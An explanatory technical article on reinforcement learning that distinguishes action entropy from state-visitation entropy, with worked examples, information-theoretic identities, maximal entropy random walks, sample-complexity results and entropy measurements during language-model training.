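# Policy action entropy and state-visitation entropy as distinct objectives

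## Randomness of actions and spread of visited states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many training methods add a bonus to the task's own reward, and two common bonuses are based on entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over a set of outcomes. Action entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is in each situation. State-visitation entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over the situations in its environment. Researchers recommend both as ways to make an agent explore, and often switch between them without saying so. But a robot that jitters at random on one spot has high action entropy and low state-visitation entropy, while a robot that follows a fixed route through every room of a building has high state-visitation entropy and zero action entropy.

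### States, policies and entropy

The Markov decision process is the standard model of the agent's situation. At each step the agent observes a state s (such as its position on a grid), chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to a single action in each state, while the uniform policy assigns equal probability to every available action.

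Tasks can continue indefinitely, so researchers usually discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that the agent's effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

The Shannon entropy of a probability distribution p is

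H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where outcomes of probability zero contribute nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has zero. A uniform choice among n outcomes has entropy log n, and no other distribution over n outcomes has as much. Many papers use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit. For continuous actions, such as the torque of a motor, an integral over a probability density replaces the sum, and the result can then be negative.

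The action entropy in a state s is the entropy of the distribution π(·|s). With four available actions, it lies between zero and two bits. Anyone who has the policy can compute it without knowing where the actions lead. This is its main difference from state-visitation entropy, which depends on both the policy and the environment.

### Three visitation distributions

Let dₜ(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. Averaging over time turns these step-by-step probabilities into a visitation distribution d(s), the share of its time that the policy spends in s. There is more than one way to take the average, and Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, define three versions together:

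- Long-run: the limit of dₜ(s) as t grows.
- Discounted: (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ dₜ(s), summed over all steps from t = 0, so that early steps weigh more.
- Fixed-horizon: (1/T) Σ dₜ(s), summed over the first T steps, which all weigh the same.

The limit in the long-run version may not exist, for example when an agent alternates forever between two states. A long-run average then replaces it.

The same policy can have different state-visitation entropies depending on how the state distribution is defined. In an environment with two states, for example, an agent might start in A, move to B at the first step and be unable to leave. The long-run distribution puts all its probability on B, so its entropy is zero. The discounted distribution with γ = 0.9 puts one tenth of its probability on A, so its entropy is 0.47 bits. Over a fixed horizon of two steps, the agent spends half its time in each state, so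 the entropy is one bit, the maximum for two states.

Published work uses different state-visitation distributions. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) maximizes the entropy of the long-run distribution. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) uses the discounted distribution, and *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) uses a fixed horizon equal to the episode length.

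All three distributions average visits over many hypothetical runs of the same policy before the entropy is taken. One could instead take the entropy of the visits within each run and then average those entropies. Because entropy is concave, the average single-run entropy never exceeds the entropy of the averaged visits, as Mutti and colleagues note, and it can be far lower. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a three-state environment in which every policy that maximizes discounted state-visitation entropy picks a state at random and then stays there. The visits spread out over many runs, but the agent hardly moves in any single run. These policies also never take an alternative first action that would have revealed an unknown fact about the environment's transitions. So maximizing state-visitation entropy does not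 guarantee that an agent learns how its environment works.

The entropy of visits also differs from coverage, the number of states the agent visits at least once. *SUN* (2026), which presents a novelty-seeking exploration method, reports both. In its grid worlds, every method compared reached every state, but the entropies differed substantially because some methods still spent most of their visits in small regions. In a pendulum task, the entropy of the new method's visits even fell, because the pendulum has to build up momentum to reach the rare positions and so swings through the common ones repeatedly.

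### The two objectives side by side

The best-known algorithm that rewards action entropy is soft actor-critic, or SAC. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, define its objective as

J(π) = Σₜ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ],

where the temperature α sets the weight of entropy against reward. As α approaches zero the ordinary objective returns. The expectation E ranges over the states and actions that the policy π itself produces at step t. A state that the policy never reaches contributes nothing, however random the policy would be there.

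The state-visitation objective of Hazan and colleagues contains no task reward. It is

H(d) = −E[ log d(s) ],

with s drawn from the visitation distribution d of the policy. A researcher who also cares about a task can add the expected reward to it, as Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do.

The comparison is easier with the reward set aside. Dividing the entropy part of the SAC objective by the number of steps in a run of fixed length gives the average action entropy under the fixed-horizon visitation distribution. The two quantities are then

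average action entropy = −E[ log π(a|s) ], with s drawn from d and a from π(·|s);

state-visitation entropy = −E[ log d(s) ], with s drawn from d.

Average action entropy and state-visitation entropy are both averages over the same states, but the first takes the logarithm of the action's probability and the second takes the logarithm of the state's probability. State-visitation entropy therefore measures how evenly the agent's visits are spread across states. Average action entropy uses the visitation distribution only to weight the randomness of the actions in each state, so an agent that spends all its time in a single state can still score the maximum.

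The policy gives the agent log π(a|s) directly at every step, but the agent does not know log d(s) in advance. The log d(s) term resembles a reward for rare states, except that it changes whenever the policy changes. Many methods therefore estimate d by repeatedly running the current policy, which requires computation that Kulkarni aims to avoid.

In the discounted version of SAC's objective, Haarnoja and colleagues start a new discounted sum of future reward and entropy at every state-action pair the policy visits and weight each sum by the probability of that pair, rather than simply multiplying each term by γᵗ. In practice, SAC also draws its training states from a replay buffer, which stores experience collected by earlier versions of the policy, so the states it averages over are not exactly those the current policy would visit.

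### A term in the update or a reward

An actor-critic algorithm trains a critic and an actor. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. The actor is the policy, which training adjusts toward actions of high value. Action entropy can be added to the training of either component, and the effects differ.

The actor's update trains the policy to maximize, at each state, the expected Q-value plus α times the action entropy. If the policy can take any form, the optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). The entropy bonus prevents the policy from settling too early on one action. It does not make any state more attractive, because it depends only on the spread of action probabilities in the agent's current state. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call this use of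 entropy the entropy cost and note that earlier algorithms, such as A3C, use entropy only in this way.

In the critic, the entropy becomes part of what the agent expects from the future. The value of a state is then

V(s) = E[ Q(s, a) ] + α H(π(·|s)), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ].

When the policy's entropy is added to the reward, an action gains value if it leads to states where the policy will act at random. Yu and colleagues call this added term the entropy reward. SAC also uses entropy to regularize policy updates, but the entropy reward is what makes it an example of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

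A small example shows how an entropy cost and an entropy reward differ. An agent chooses between two doors, and there is no task reward. The left door leads to a room with one available action and the right door to a room with four. The episode ends after one action in either room. Set α = 1 and leave out discounting. With the entropy cost alone, both doors have value zero, so the agent picks each half the time. Its action entropy is one bit at the doors and, on average, one more bit in the rooms. With the entropy reward, the right door has value log 4 and the left door zero, so under the exponential rule the agent picks the right door four times in five. The entropy at the doors drops to 0.72 bits, but the expected total rises from 2 bits to 2.32. The agent accepts less randomness at the doors to get more in the rooms, which changes how often it visits each room.

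This pull can harm performance when the agent also has a task. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, a 2025 paper, gives a toy problem in which actions below zero lead from the start state to a good state and all other actions lead to a bad one. In the good state, only a narrow band of actions leads to the positive final reward, so a competent policy must be precise there. In the bad state, every action leads to the same negative reward, so the policy can be fully random without changing the reward. SAC assigned higher values to the actions that lead to the bad state, and its policy at the start state centred on those actions.

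Yu and colleagues say that most work on entropy regularization does not distinguish in any depth between the effects of rewarding entropy and of using it in the actor's update. Their experiments on continuous control tasks suggest that it should, because using entropy only in the actor's update gave performance and robustness comparable to or better than those of full SAC. A good result for SAC is therefore weak evidence that the entropy reward, which steers the agent among states, is responsible.

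### What the exploration claims mean

The two entropies are confused largely because of the word "exploration". Haarnoja and colleagues write that under their objective the policy is "incentivized to explore more widely". They explain that entropy does this by "increasing the value of regions of state space that lead to high-entropy behavior". A follow-up from the same group, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), repeats the claim about wider exploration, although it describes the objective as maximizing the policy's entropy at each visited state. OpenAI's tutorial page *Soft Actor-Critic* states more bluntly that "increasing entropy results in more exploration". The implementation it documents starts training with 10,000 steps of uniformly random actions to improve exploration.

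Exploring can mean trying different actions in states the agent already reaches, or it can mean reaching new states. Action entropy directly measures the first. Yu and colleagues explain the usual reason for expecting it to encourage the second as well. The policy has had little training in unfamiliar states, so it acts almost at random there, and the resulting high entropy bonus attracts the agent to those states. This argument has some force early in training but weakens later, because a policy can also stay random in a familiar state if all the actions there are equally good, as in the bad state of the toy problem above. The bonus does not distinguish such a state from one the agent has never seen.

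Recent papers still conflate action entropy with state-visitation entropy. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) divides existing exploration strategies into two main groups, those that add noise to the agent's actions and those that maximize entropy as SAC does, and calls the second the more principled framework. Both groups make actions more random, so a method that rewards visiting states evenly does not clearly fit into either.

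Other researchers warn against equating policy entropy with state entropy. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, study language-model agents that act over many turns in text-based environments. One of their trained agents repeated an invalid action until it ran out of steps, and another kept going back and forth between a fridge and a microwave. In reviewing earlier work, they say that state entropy broadens coverage, whereas policy entropy "mainly injects noise along a dominant path". They take this contrast partly from Ashlag and colleagues, who offer it as an intuition about what typically happens and illustrate it with 50 runs of a simulated manipulation task. The contrast is plausible as a description of trained agents, but it leaves open how much the two entropies can differ, and in which environments.

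In a fixed environment with zero task reward and one chosen version of the visitation distribution, does a policy with the highest possible average action entropy also have the highest possible state-visitation entropy? If not, how large can the shortfall be? The converse question is how much action entropy a policy must have if it maximizes state-visitation entropy. The benchmark for state-visitation entropy must be the highest attainable value, not the logarithm of the number of states, because an environment may contain states that no policy can visit as often as the rest.

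## The equations that connect the two entropies

Three identities and one inequality from information theory largely show how far action entropy and state-visitation entropy can differ. Here S is a state drawn from the visitation distribution, A is the action the agent takes there, and S′ is the next state. The conditional entropy H(A|S) is the uncertainty about A that remains once S is known, averaged over S, so it is the average action entropy. Values are in bits unless otherwise stated.

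### States and actions together

The probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a is d(s)π(a|s). The logarithm turns this product into a sum, log d(s) + log π(a|s). Averaging over states and actions and changing the sign gives

H(S, A) = H(S) + H(A|S).

State-action entropy is state-visitation entropy plus average action entropy.

As a check, suppose an agent moves between two rooms. In the left room it stays or crosses with probability 1/2 each. In the right room it stays with probability 3/4 and crosses with 1/4. Crossings in the two directions must balance in the long run, so the agent spends a third of its time on the left and two thirds on the right, which gives H(S) = 0.918. The action entropy is 1 in the left room and 0.811 in the right, so the average is H(A|S) = 0.874. The four combinations of room and action have probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. Their joint entropy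 is 1.792, which equals 0.918 + 0.874.

The joint state-action entropy is a sum, so a method that maximizes it can raise one part at the expense of the other. A high score can therefore come from either part.

### The entropy of a whole path

A path is the full sequence of states and actions in a run of T steps, ending in the state that the last action produces. Its probability is the probability of the start state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the resulting transition. Taking logarithms and averaging as before gives

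H(path) = H(S₀) + Σ H(Aₜ|Sₜ) + Σ H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ, Aₜ),

with both sums running from t = 0 to T − 1. The three parts are the entropy of the start state, the entropy of the actions and the entropy of the transitions. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, prove this relation for runs that begin in a fixed state, where the first part is zero.

As a one-step check, suppose an agent starts in either of two states with equal probability and presses one of two buttons at random. Each button has its intended effect with probability 0.9 and the other button's effect with probability 0.1. The entropies of the starting state, the action, and the outcome given both are 1, 1 and 0.469 bits, which add up to 2.469 bits. Calculating the entropy directly from the eight possible paths, four with probability 0.225 each and four with probability 0.025 each, also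 gives 2.469 bits.

The entropy part of the SAC objective is the middle sum alone. With a fixed start and deterministic transitions, the other terms are zero, so rewarding action entropy is the same as rewarding path entropy. The two differ when transitions are random, because path entropy also counts that randomness. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes the maximum occupancy principle, a proposal that agents act to fill the space of possible paths. The principle's objective weights action entropy and transition entropy separately, and it reduces to a discounted sum of action entropies when the transition weight is zero.

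Path entropy measures how unpredictable an agent's route is, and an unpredictable route can still visit few states. An agent that picks one of two rooms at random at every step adds one bit of path entropy each time, but its state-visitation entropy can never exceed one bit.

### From actions to next states

Actions affect the spread of visits only through the states they lead to. The link is the mutual information between action and next state, the amount that knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other. As Kiefer sets out, mutual information can start from either variable. For an agent whose current state is known, this means

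H(A|S) − H(A|S, S′) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S, A).

(The largest value that this shared information can take, over all ways of choosing actions, is the agent's one-step empowerment.) Moving the last term to the other side gives the next-state entropy:

H(S′|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S, S′) + H(S′|S, A).

The subtracted term is the uncertainty about which action the agent took, given its current and next states. Redundant actions, which lead from a state to the same next state, make this term positive. The added term is the noise in the environment.

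Suppose a state has four actions, two of which lead to the same next state, and a policy picks each action with probability 1/4. The action entropy is 2 bits. Half the time, an observer who sees the next state cannot tell which of the two redundant actions the agent took, so we subtract 0.5 bits. The transitions have no noise, so there is nothing to add. This gives a next-state entropy of 1.5 bits, the same value we get directly from the outcome probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

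Noise adds most to next-state entropy when the policy is predictable. Suppose an agent can step left or right and slips in the opposite direction one time in ten. If it always chooses right, its action entropy is zero and the noise supplies all 0.469 bits of next-state entropy. If it chooses at random, the noise still adds 0.469 bits, but an observer can no longer infer the action with certainty from the next state, and this uncertainty subtracts 0.469 bits. The next-state entropy is then 1 bit, the same as it would be without slipping.

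### Action entropy as a floor

In the long run, one more step leaves the visitation distribution unchanged, so S′ has the same distribution as S. Knowledge of the current state cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the next one. Together these facts give

H(S′|S) ≤ H(S′) = H(S).

In the two-room example, the transitions are deterministic and the two actions lead to different rooms, so H(S′|S) equals the action entropy, 0.874. This is 0.044 below H(S), which is 0.918. The difference is the mutual information between successive states, which measures how well the agent's current room predicts its next one. For a robot on a fixed tour of a building, the current room fully determines the next, so the mutual information equals H(S).

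Combining the inequality with the next-state formula gives a floor. If transitions are deterministic and no actions are redundant, both correction terms are zero, so

H(A|S) ≤ H(S).

State-visitation entropy can then never fall below average action entropy. For example, without redundancy or noise, an agent with 0.1 bits of state-visitation entropy can have at most 0.1 bits of average action entropy. The jittering robot of the previous section is possible only because its actions are redundant, since they all leave it where it was.

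For most environments, though, the floor is very low. Four actions give at most 2 bits, the entropy of an even spread over four states, while an even spread over 10,000 states has 13.3 bits of entropy. Adding states to an environment widens this gap, because it raises the target entropy but not the floor, which depends on the number of actions.

The other two visitation distributions have slightly weaker lower bounds. The discounted distribution is a mixture that gives weight 1 − γ to the start states and γ to the states that follow a visited state. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, so H(S) ≥ γH(S′|S). At γ = 0.99, a lower bound of 2 bits becomes 1.98 bits. Over a fixed horizon of T visited states, the state reached by the last action isn't counted, so the lower bound is the sum of the next-state entropies of the first T − 1 steps, divided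 by T.

### When the uniform policy spreads visits evenly

In some environments, the uniform policy, which has the highest action entropy, also has the highest possible state-visitation entropy. Its transition probabilities form a matrix with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Every row sums to one because the agent must go somewhere. If every column also sums to one, an even distribution over the n states stays even, because the probability of being in a given state one step later is 1/n times the sum of that state's column, which is 1/n. If the agent can also get from every state to every other, this is the only distribution that stays unchanged, and the agent's long-run share of time in each state is 1/n. The state-visitation entropy is then log n, the maximum.

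A square grid with wrap-around edges meets this condition. An agent that walks off one side reappears on the opposite side, so every cell has four neighbours. Under the uniform policy, an agent in any of those neighbours moves to the cell a quarter of the time, so every column of the transition matrix sums to one. On a 100-by-100 grid, this policy has 2 bits of action entropy and 13.3 bits of state-visitation entropy, both at their maximum. A grid with walls also meets the condition if a move into a wall leaves the agent in place and still counts as an action.

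On the wrap-around grid, every policy with maximal action entropy also has maximal state-visitation entropy. The converse is false, because a fixed tour of all 10,000 cells has maximal state-visitation entropy but zero action entropy.

Choosing uniformly among the exits at each state may not maximize path entropy when states have different numbers of exits. *The various facets of random walk entropy* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2010) compares two random walks on a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. The ordinary walk takes each link from the current node with equal probability, and its long-run share of time at a node is proportional to the node's number of links. The maximal entropy random walk makes all paths of the same length between the same two endpoints equally likely. It is less random at some nodes but has the highest path entropy overall. The two walks are the same when every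 node has the same number of links.

A corridor of four rooms shows the difference. Each end room has one exit and each middle room has two. The path entropy of the maximal walk grows at each step by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 elsewhere. For this corridor the eigenvalue is 1.618, so path entropy grows by 0.694 bits per step. To reach this rate, an agent in a middle room moves to the other middle room with probability 0.618. The table compares this policy with two others.

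| Policy in the corridor | Average action entropy | State-visitation entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Each exit equally likely | 0.667 | 1.918 |
| Maximal entropy random walk | 0.694 | 1.851 |
| Crosses between the middle rooms on 1% of visits to them | 0.041 | 2.000 |

Average action entropy is highest when the agent spends more time in the middle rooms, where it has a choice of moves, and this makes its visits less even. Under the last policy, the agent mostly moves back and forth between an end room and its neighbour, but in the long run it spends almost equal time in each of the four rooms.

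### When paths never rejoin

The maxima can also coincide in a tree-shaped environment, where exactly one path leads from the start to each state. Each end state then corresponds to exactly one path, so the end state and the path have the same entropy. With deterministic transitions, path entropy is the sum of the action entropies, so a policy that maximizes the summed action entropy of a run also maximizes the entropy of the run's end state.

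Three random left-or-right choices in a branching tree lead to eight equally likely end states, so the actions and the end state each have 3 bits of entropy. If the same three choices move an agent along a line, paths can rejoin, because left-right and right-left lead to the same point. The agent ends at one of four positions with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which have an entropy of 1.81 bits. The other 1.19 bits describe the order of the moves, which can't be recovered from the final position.

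The previous section's example, with a left-hand door to a room with one action and a right-hand door to a room with four, is also a tree if the five possible endings count as separate states. The policy that picks the right-hand door four times in five makes all five endings equally likely, so its total action entropy is log 5, or 2.32 bits. This policy maximizes the entropy of the end state, but an agent that maximized the entropy of its visits to the start, the rooms and the endings, weighted equally, would pick the right-hand door only two times in three, because an uneven split between the rooms lowers that entropy. If every state has the same number of actions, this conflict disappears, since the uniform policy spreads the agent as evenly as possible at every depth of the tree.

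### Language models: token sequences and meanings

Text generation is an example of a tree. The state is the prompt and everything the language model has written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Each token lengthens the text, so two different sequences never lead to the same state. For a given prompt, the summed action entropy equals the entropy of the finished text.

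Finished texts can still share a meaning. Let Y be the text and Z its meaning, such as the final answer or the method of solution, and suppose each text has exactly one meaning. The same rule that split state-action entropy gives

H(Y) = H(Z) + H(Y|Z).

A model that chooses equally between two methods of solving a problem, and equally among eight wordings of each, has 1 + 3 = 4 bits of entropy. If training removes one method but leaves the other with 32 equally likely wordings, the total rises to 5 bits while the entropy over methods falls to zero. The 32 wordings are separate branches of the tree, but they all have the same meaning.

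Yu, Li and Wu (2026) use this split in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer. They apply it to correct and validly reasoned solutions, grouped by strategy. They also note that the "policy entropy" training systems usually log is a per-token average, whereas the entropy of a text depends on the total over all its tokens. A text of 100 tokens at 0.3 bits each has a total of 30 bits, while one of 50 tokens at 0.5 bits each has a higher average but a total of 25.

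Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions during training. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses to each question in five mathematics benchmarks, before and after this kind of training. They computed the average entropy per token and the entropy of the final answers, grouping responses that gave the same answer. In ProRL, a small model with unusually long training, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both entropies fell in two AceReason models and in Skywork. Skywork ended with lower token entropy than the AceReason model trained from the same starting point (0.16 against 0.23) but higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

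Part of the fall in answer entropy comes from higher accuracy on questions with a single right answer. ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% over the same training. But accuracy does not explain the whole fall. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports a similar analysis of two smaller models with 256 responses per question. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model almost never answered correctly, where the trained model often settled on a wrong answer. The comparison is still limited because Wu and colleagues average entropy over tokens, so a change in response length could make the entropy of the whole text move differently from the figures they report.

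The evidence on strategies is more limited. Yu, Li and Wu trained models of two sizes with six methods and measured the effective number of correct strategies per problem, which is the exponential of the strategies' entropy in nats. The trained models retained between 83.7% and 99.9% of the original model's effective number. With one method, GTPO, token entropy fell close to zero early in training, yet the smaller model retained 83.7% and the larger 85.9%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting number, because the effective number cannot fall below one. If a problem had 1.2 effective strategies before training, a retention of 83% would mean that only one was left. The experiment also used one family of models and a single training run per method and size. It is better evidence that token entropy is a poor proxy for variety of strategies than it is of how much variety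 training removes.

### Learning to maximize path entropy or visitation entropy

In environments that are not trees, maximizing path entropy and maximizing visitation entropy are different learning problems. Tiapkin and colleagues study both in environments with n states, k actions in each state and episodes of T steps, where the agent receives no reward and does not know the transition probabilities. Unlike the versions used so far, their visitation entropy covers state-action pairs, so by the first relation it includes action entropy. It also adds up the entropies at each step instead of first averaging the visits over steps. For a fixed route through 20 rooms, the summed entropy is zero because the agent's position at each step is certain, but the entropy of the averaged distribution is 4.3 bits.

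They prove that

path entropy ≤ summed visitation entropy ≤ T × path entropy.

The left-hand gap measures how strongly the steps of a run depend on one another. Suppose an agent tosses a coin once and then follows one of two separate fixed routes for the rest of a 20-step run. Its path entropy is 1 bit. Each step viewed alone also has 1 bit of entropy, so the summed visitation entropy is 20 bits, which is the upper limit.

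Path entropy is easier to maximize because it breaks into rewards that do not depend on the policy. An agent can plan backwards from the end of the episode, as in SAC with α = 1, using the entropy of each transition as the reward. If transitions are deterministic, that reward is zero and the solution is the uniform policy. At the last step all actions are equally good, so every state has value log k, where k is the number of actions. At the step before, all actions therefore lead to states of equal value, so the uniform policy is optimal there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier step.

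This shortcut doesn't work for visitation entropy, because its reward for rare states changes with the policy. Tiapkin and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a forecaster, which predicts the agent's state-action pairs, and a sampler, which gets a higher reward for visiting pairs to which the forecaster gave low probability. Their algorithm, EntGame, repeats the game and returns a random mixture of all the policies the sampler used.

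Their theoretical results bound the sample complexity, the number of episodes that suffice to come within ε of the maximum with high probability. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For the first row, they converted the result of Hazan and colleagues to fixed-length episodes.

| Objective | Algorithm | Sufficient number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Visitation entropy | MaxEnt (Hazan and colleagues) | T⁴n²k/ε³ + n³/ε⁶ |
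| Visitation entropy | EntGame | T⁴n²k/ε² + Tnk/ε |
| Visitation entropy | RegEntGame | T²nk/ε² + T⁸n⁴k/ε |
| Path entropy | UCBVI-Ent | T³nk/ε² + T³n²k/ε |
| Path entropy | RL-Explore-Ent | T⁸n⁴k/ε |

The last row contains the main result. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies a 1/ε² bound by 100 but a 1/ε bound by only 10. The faster rate is possible because the entropy bonus makes the best policy change smoothly with the estimated values, so a small error in the estimates reduces path entropy by only about the square of that error. Estimates accurate to √ε are therefore enough, and they take about 1/ε episodes. RegEntGame uses the same technique for the visitation problem, but its bound still has a 1/ε² term.

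These bounds are limited evidence that visitation entropy is harder to learn, because they are all upper bounds and Tiapkin and colleagues have no matching lower bounds for either problem. They conjecture that visitation entropy also allows a rate of 1/ε. The faster bound, for RL-Explore-Ent, also contains large powers. For an environment with 31 states and episodes of 20 steps, it drops below the bound for the simpler UCBVI-Ent only when ε is smaller than about one hundred-billionth. The results do establish that visitation entropy needs fewer episodes than reward-free exploration, in which the agent must learn enough to perform well under any reward chosen later. A known lower bound for reward-free exploration grows with the square of the number of states, while the leading term for RegEntGame grows only linearly.

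Tiapkin and colleagues compared the two optimal policies in a chain of 31 states, where the agent starts in the middle, moves left or right for 20 steps and slips in the opposite direction one time in ten. They computed both policies from the true transition probabilities, using the averaged version of visitation entropy here. The policy that maximized visitation entropy spread its visits most evenly, while the one that maximized path entropy was almost the same as acting at random. Twenty steps are too few for random moves to cover the chain evenly. The typical distance of a random walk from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about 4 states here, and the ends are 15 away. In the long run, random moves would cover the chain evenly, provided that a move past either end leaves the agent in place. A 21-by-21 grid gave a similar result to the 20-step chain.

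In a variant of the chain, reaching the left end sent the agent to a random state. The policy that maximized path entropy then visited the left side more often, because unpredictable transitions count towards path entropy as much as unpredictable choices do. In the original chain, the learning algorithm UCBVI-Ent spread its visits more evenly than the optimal policy it was meant to approximate. Its creators attribute this to the bonuses it adds for rarely tried actions. In the variant, without those bonuses, it kept acting like a random policy and did not discover the advantage of reaching the left end.

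## What an agent does when action entropy is its only goal

When the task reward is zero, the soft actor-critic objective contains only the agent's present and future action entropy. As the previous section showed, the uniform policy is then optimal in episodes of fixed length with deterministic transitions and k actions in every state. The same holds for tasks that continue indefinitely. The uniform policy can be suboptimal when some states offer more actions than others. The optimal policy then leads the agent toward states with many actions, and it may leave most of the environment almost unvisited.

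### The value of future choices

Here α = 1, transitions are deterministic, the task never ends, and the discount factor γ is below 1. The state reached from s by action a is s_a, and V(s) is the largest discounted sum of action entropies that any policy can achieve from s onwards. The formulas use natural logarithms, and the results below are in bits.

Suppose the values of the next states are already known. In state s the agent needs a probability p(a) for each action that maximizes

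Σ p(a) [ −log p(a) + γV(s_a) ].

The first term favours an even spread over the actions, and the second favours actions that lead to valuable states. To find the best compromise, let Z = Σ exp(γV(s_a)) and q(a) = exp(γV(s_a))/Z. The numbers q(a) sum to one, so they form a probability distribution. Since γV(s_a) = log Z + log q(a), the expression above equals

log Z − Σ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) ).

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best choice is therefore p = q, and the best attainable value is log Z:

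V(s) = log Σ exp(γV(s_a)), with π(a|s) = exp(γV(s_a)) / Z.

This is the soft Bellman equation with zero reward. It replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

The equation has only one solution. If the largest difference between two solutions in any state were D, their right-hand sides would differ by at most γD, so D would have to be zero. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proves uniqueness for a more general version, which allows random transitions and can reward their entropy too. It also shows that the solution can be computed by starting from arbitrary values and applying the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

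### The same number of actions in every state

If every state offers k actions, assigning the same value V to every state solves the equation. Substituting it gives V = log(k exp(γV)) = log k + γV, so V = log k/(1 − γ). Because the solution is unique, this is the optimal value. All actions lead to equally valuable states, so the optimal policy gives each action probability 1/k.

A shorter proof also covers random transitions. A choice among k actions has an entropy of at most log k, and the uniform policy reaches that limit at every step. Any policy that is less random in a state it visits collects less total entropy.

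Neither proof depends on the layout of the environment. A maze, an open field and a building full of one-way doors all have the same optimal policy if the agent has the same number of actions everywhere. The result does not require symmetry, although Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give symmetric open space as the case in which a random walk is optimal. The argument also extends to continuous actions, such as motor torques, if the permitted range is the same in every state.

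Many grid worlds meet this condition because they offer four moves in every cell and leave the agent in place when it walks into a wall. If the task has no end, an agent trained there on action entropy alone learns to pick moves uniformly at random, which an agent can do without training. It therefore travels only as widely as a random walk would take it.

### Different numbers of actions

The effect of unequal action counts is easiest to see with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Treat the environment as a graph, with states as nodes and actions as links. Let N_T(s) be the number of different paths of T steps that start in s. With no steps left there is one (empty) path, and with more steps the paths from s are those that continue from each of its neighbours:

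N_T(s) = Σ N_{T−1}(s_a).

This is the soft Bellman equation with γ = 1 and V = log N. The optimal agent therefore picks each action with probability proportional to the number of paths that remain after it, which makes all complete paths equally likely. *Maximal entropy random walks and central Markov chains* (2025) derives the same rule by maximizing path entropy up to a fixed distance from the start.

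The four-room corridor of the previous section illustrates the rule. With two steps left, two paths start from an end room and three from a middle room. An agent in a middle room with three steps left therefore moves to the other middle room with probability 3/5. With four steps left the probability is 5/8, and with five it is 8/13. These fractions approach 0.618, the probability of the same move in the maximal entropy random walk.

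The discounted problem reaches the same limit. As γ approaches 1, the values V(s) grow without bound, but the differences between them do not. Write V(s) = c + h(s), where c is the value of some reference state. The soft Bellman equation becomes

exp((1 − γ)c) · exp(h(s)) = Σ exp(γh(s_a)).

In the limit, the first factor settles to a constant λ. With ψ(s) = exp(h(s)), what remains is

λψ(s) = Σ ψ(s_a).

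In matrix form this is Aψ = λψ, where the entry A_ij counts the actions that lead from state i to state j. So ψ is an eigenvector of A. If the agent can get from every state to every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that A has exactly one eigenvector with only positive entries, apart from its overall scale, and that it belongs to the largest eigenvalue. The optimal probability of moving from i to j is then

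P_ij = A_ij ψ_j / (λψ_i),

which is the formula by which Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008), in *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, define the maximal entropy random walk. Duda (2011), in *From Maximal Entropy Random Walk to quantum thermodynamics*, traces the basic formulas back to at least 1984, when they served to sample paths evenly in computer simulations.

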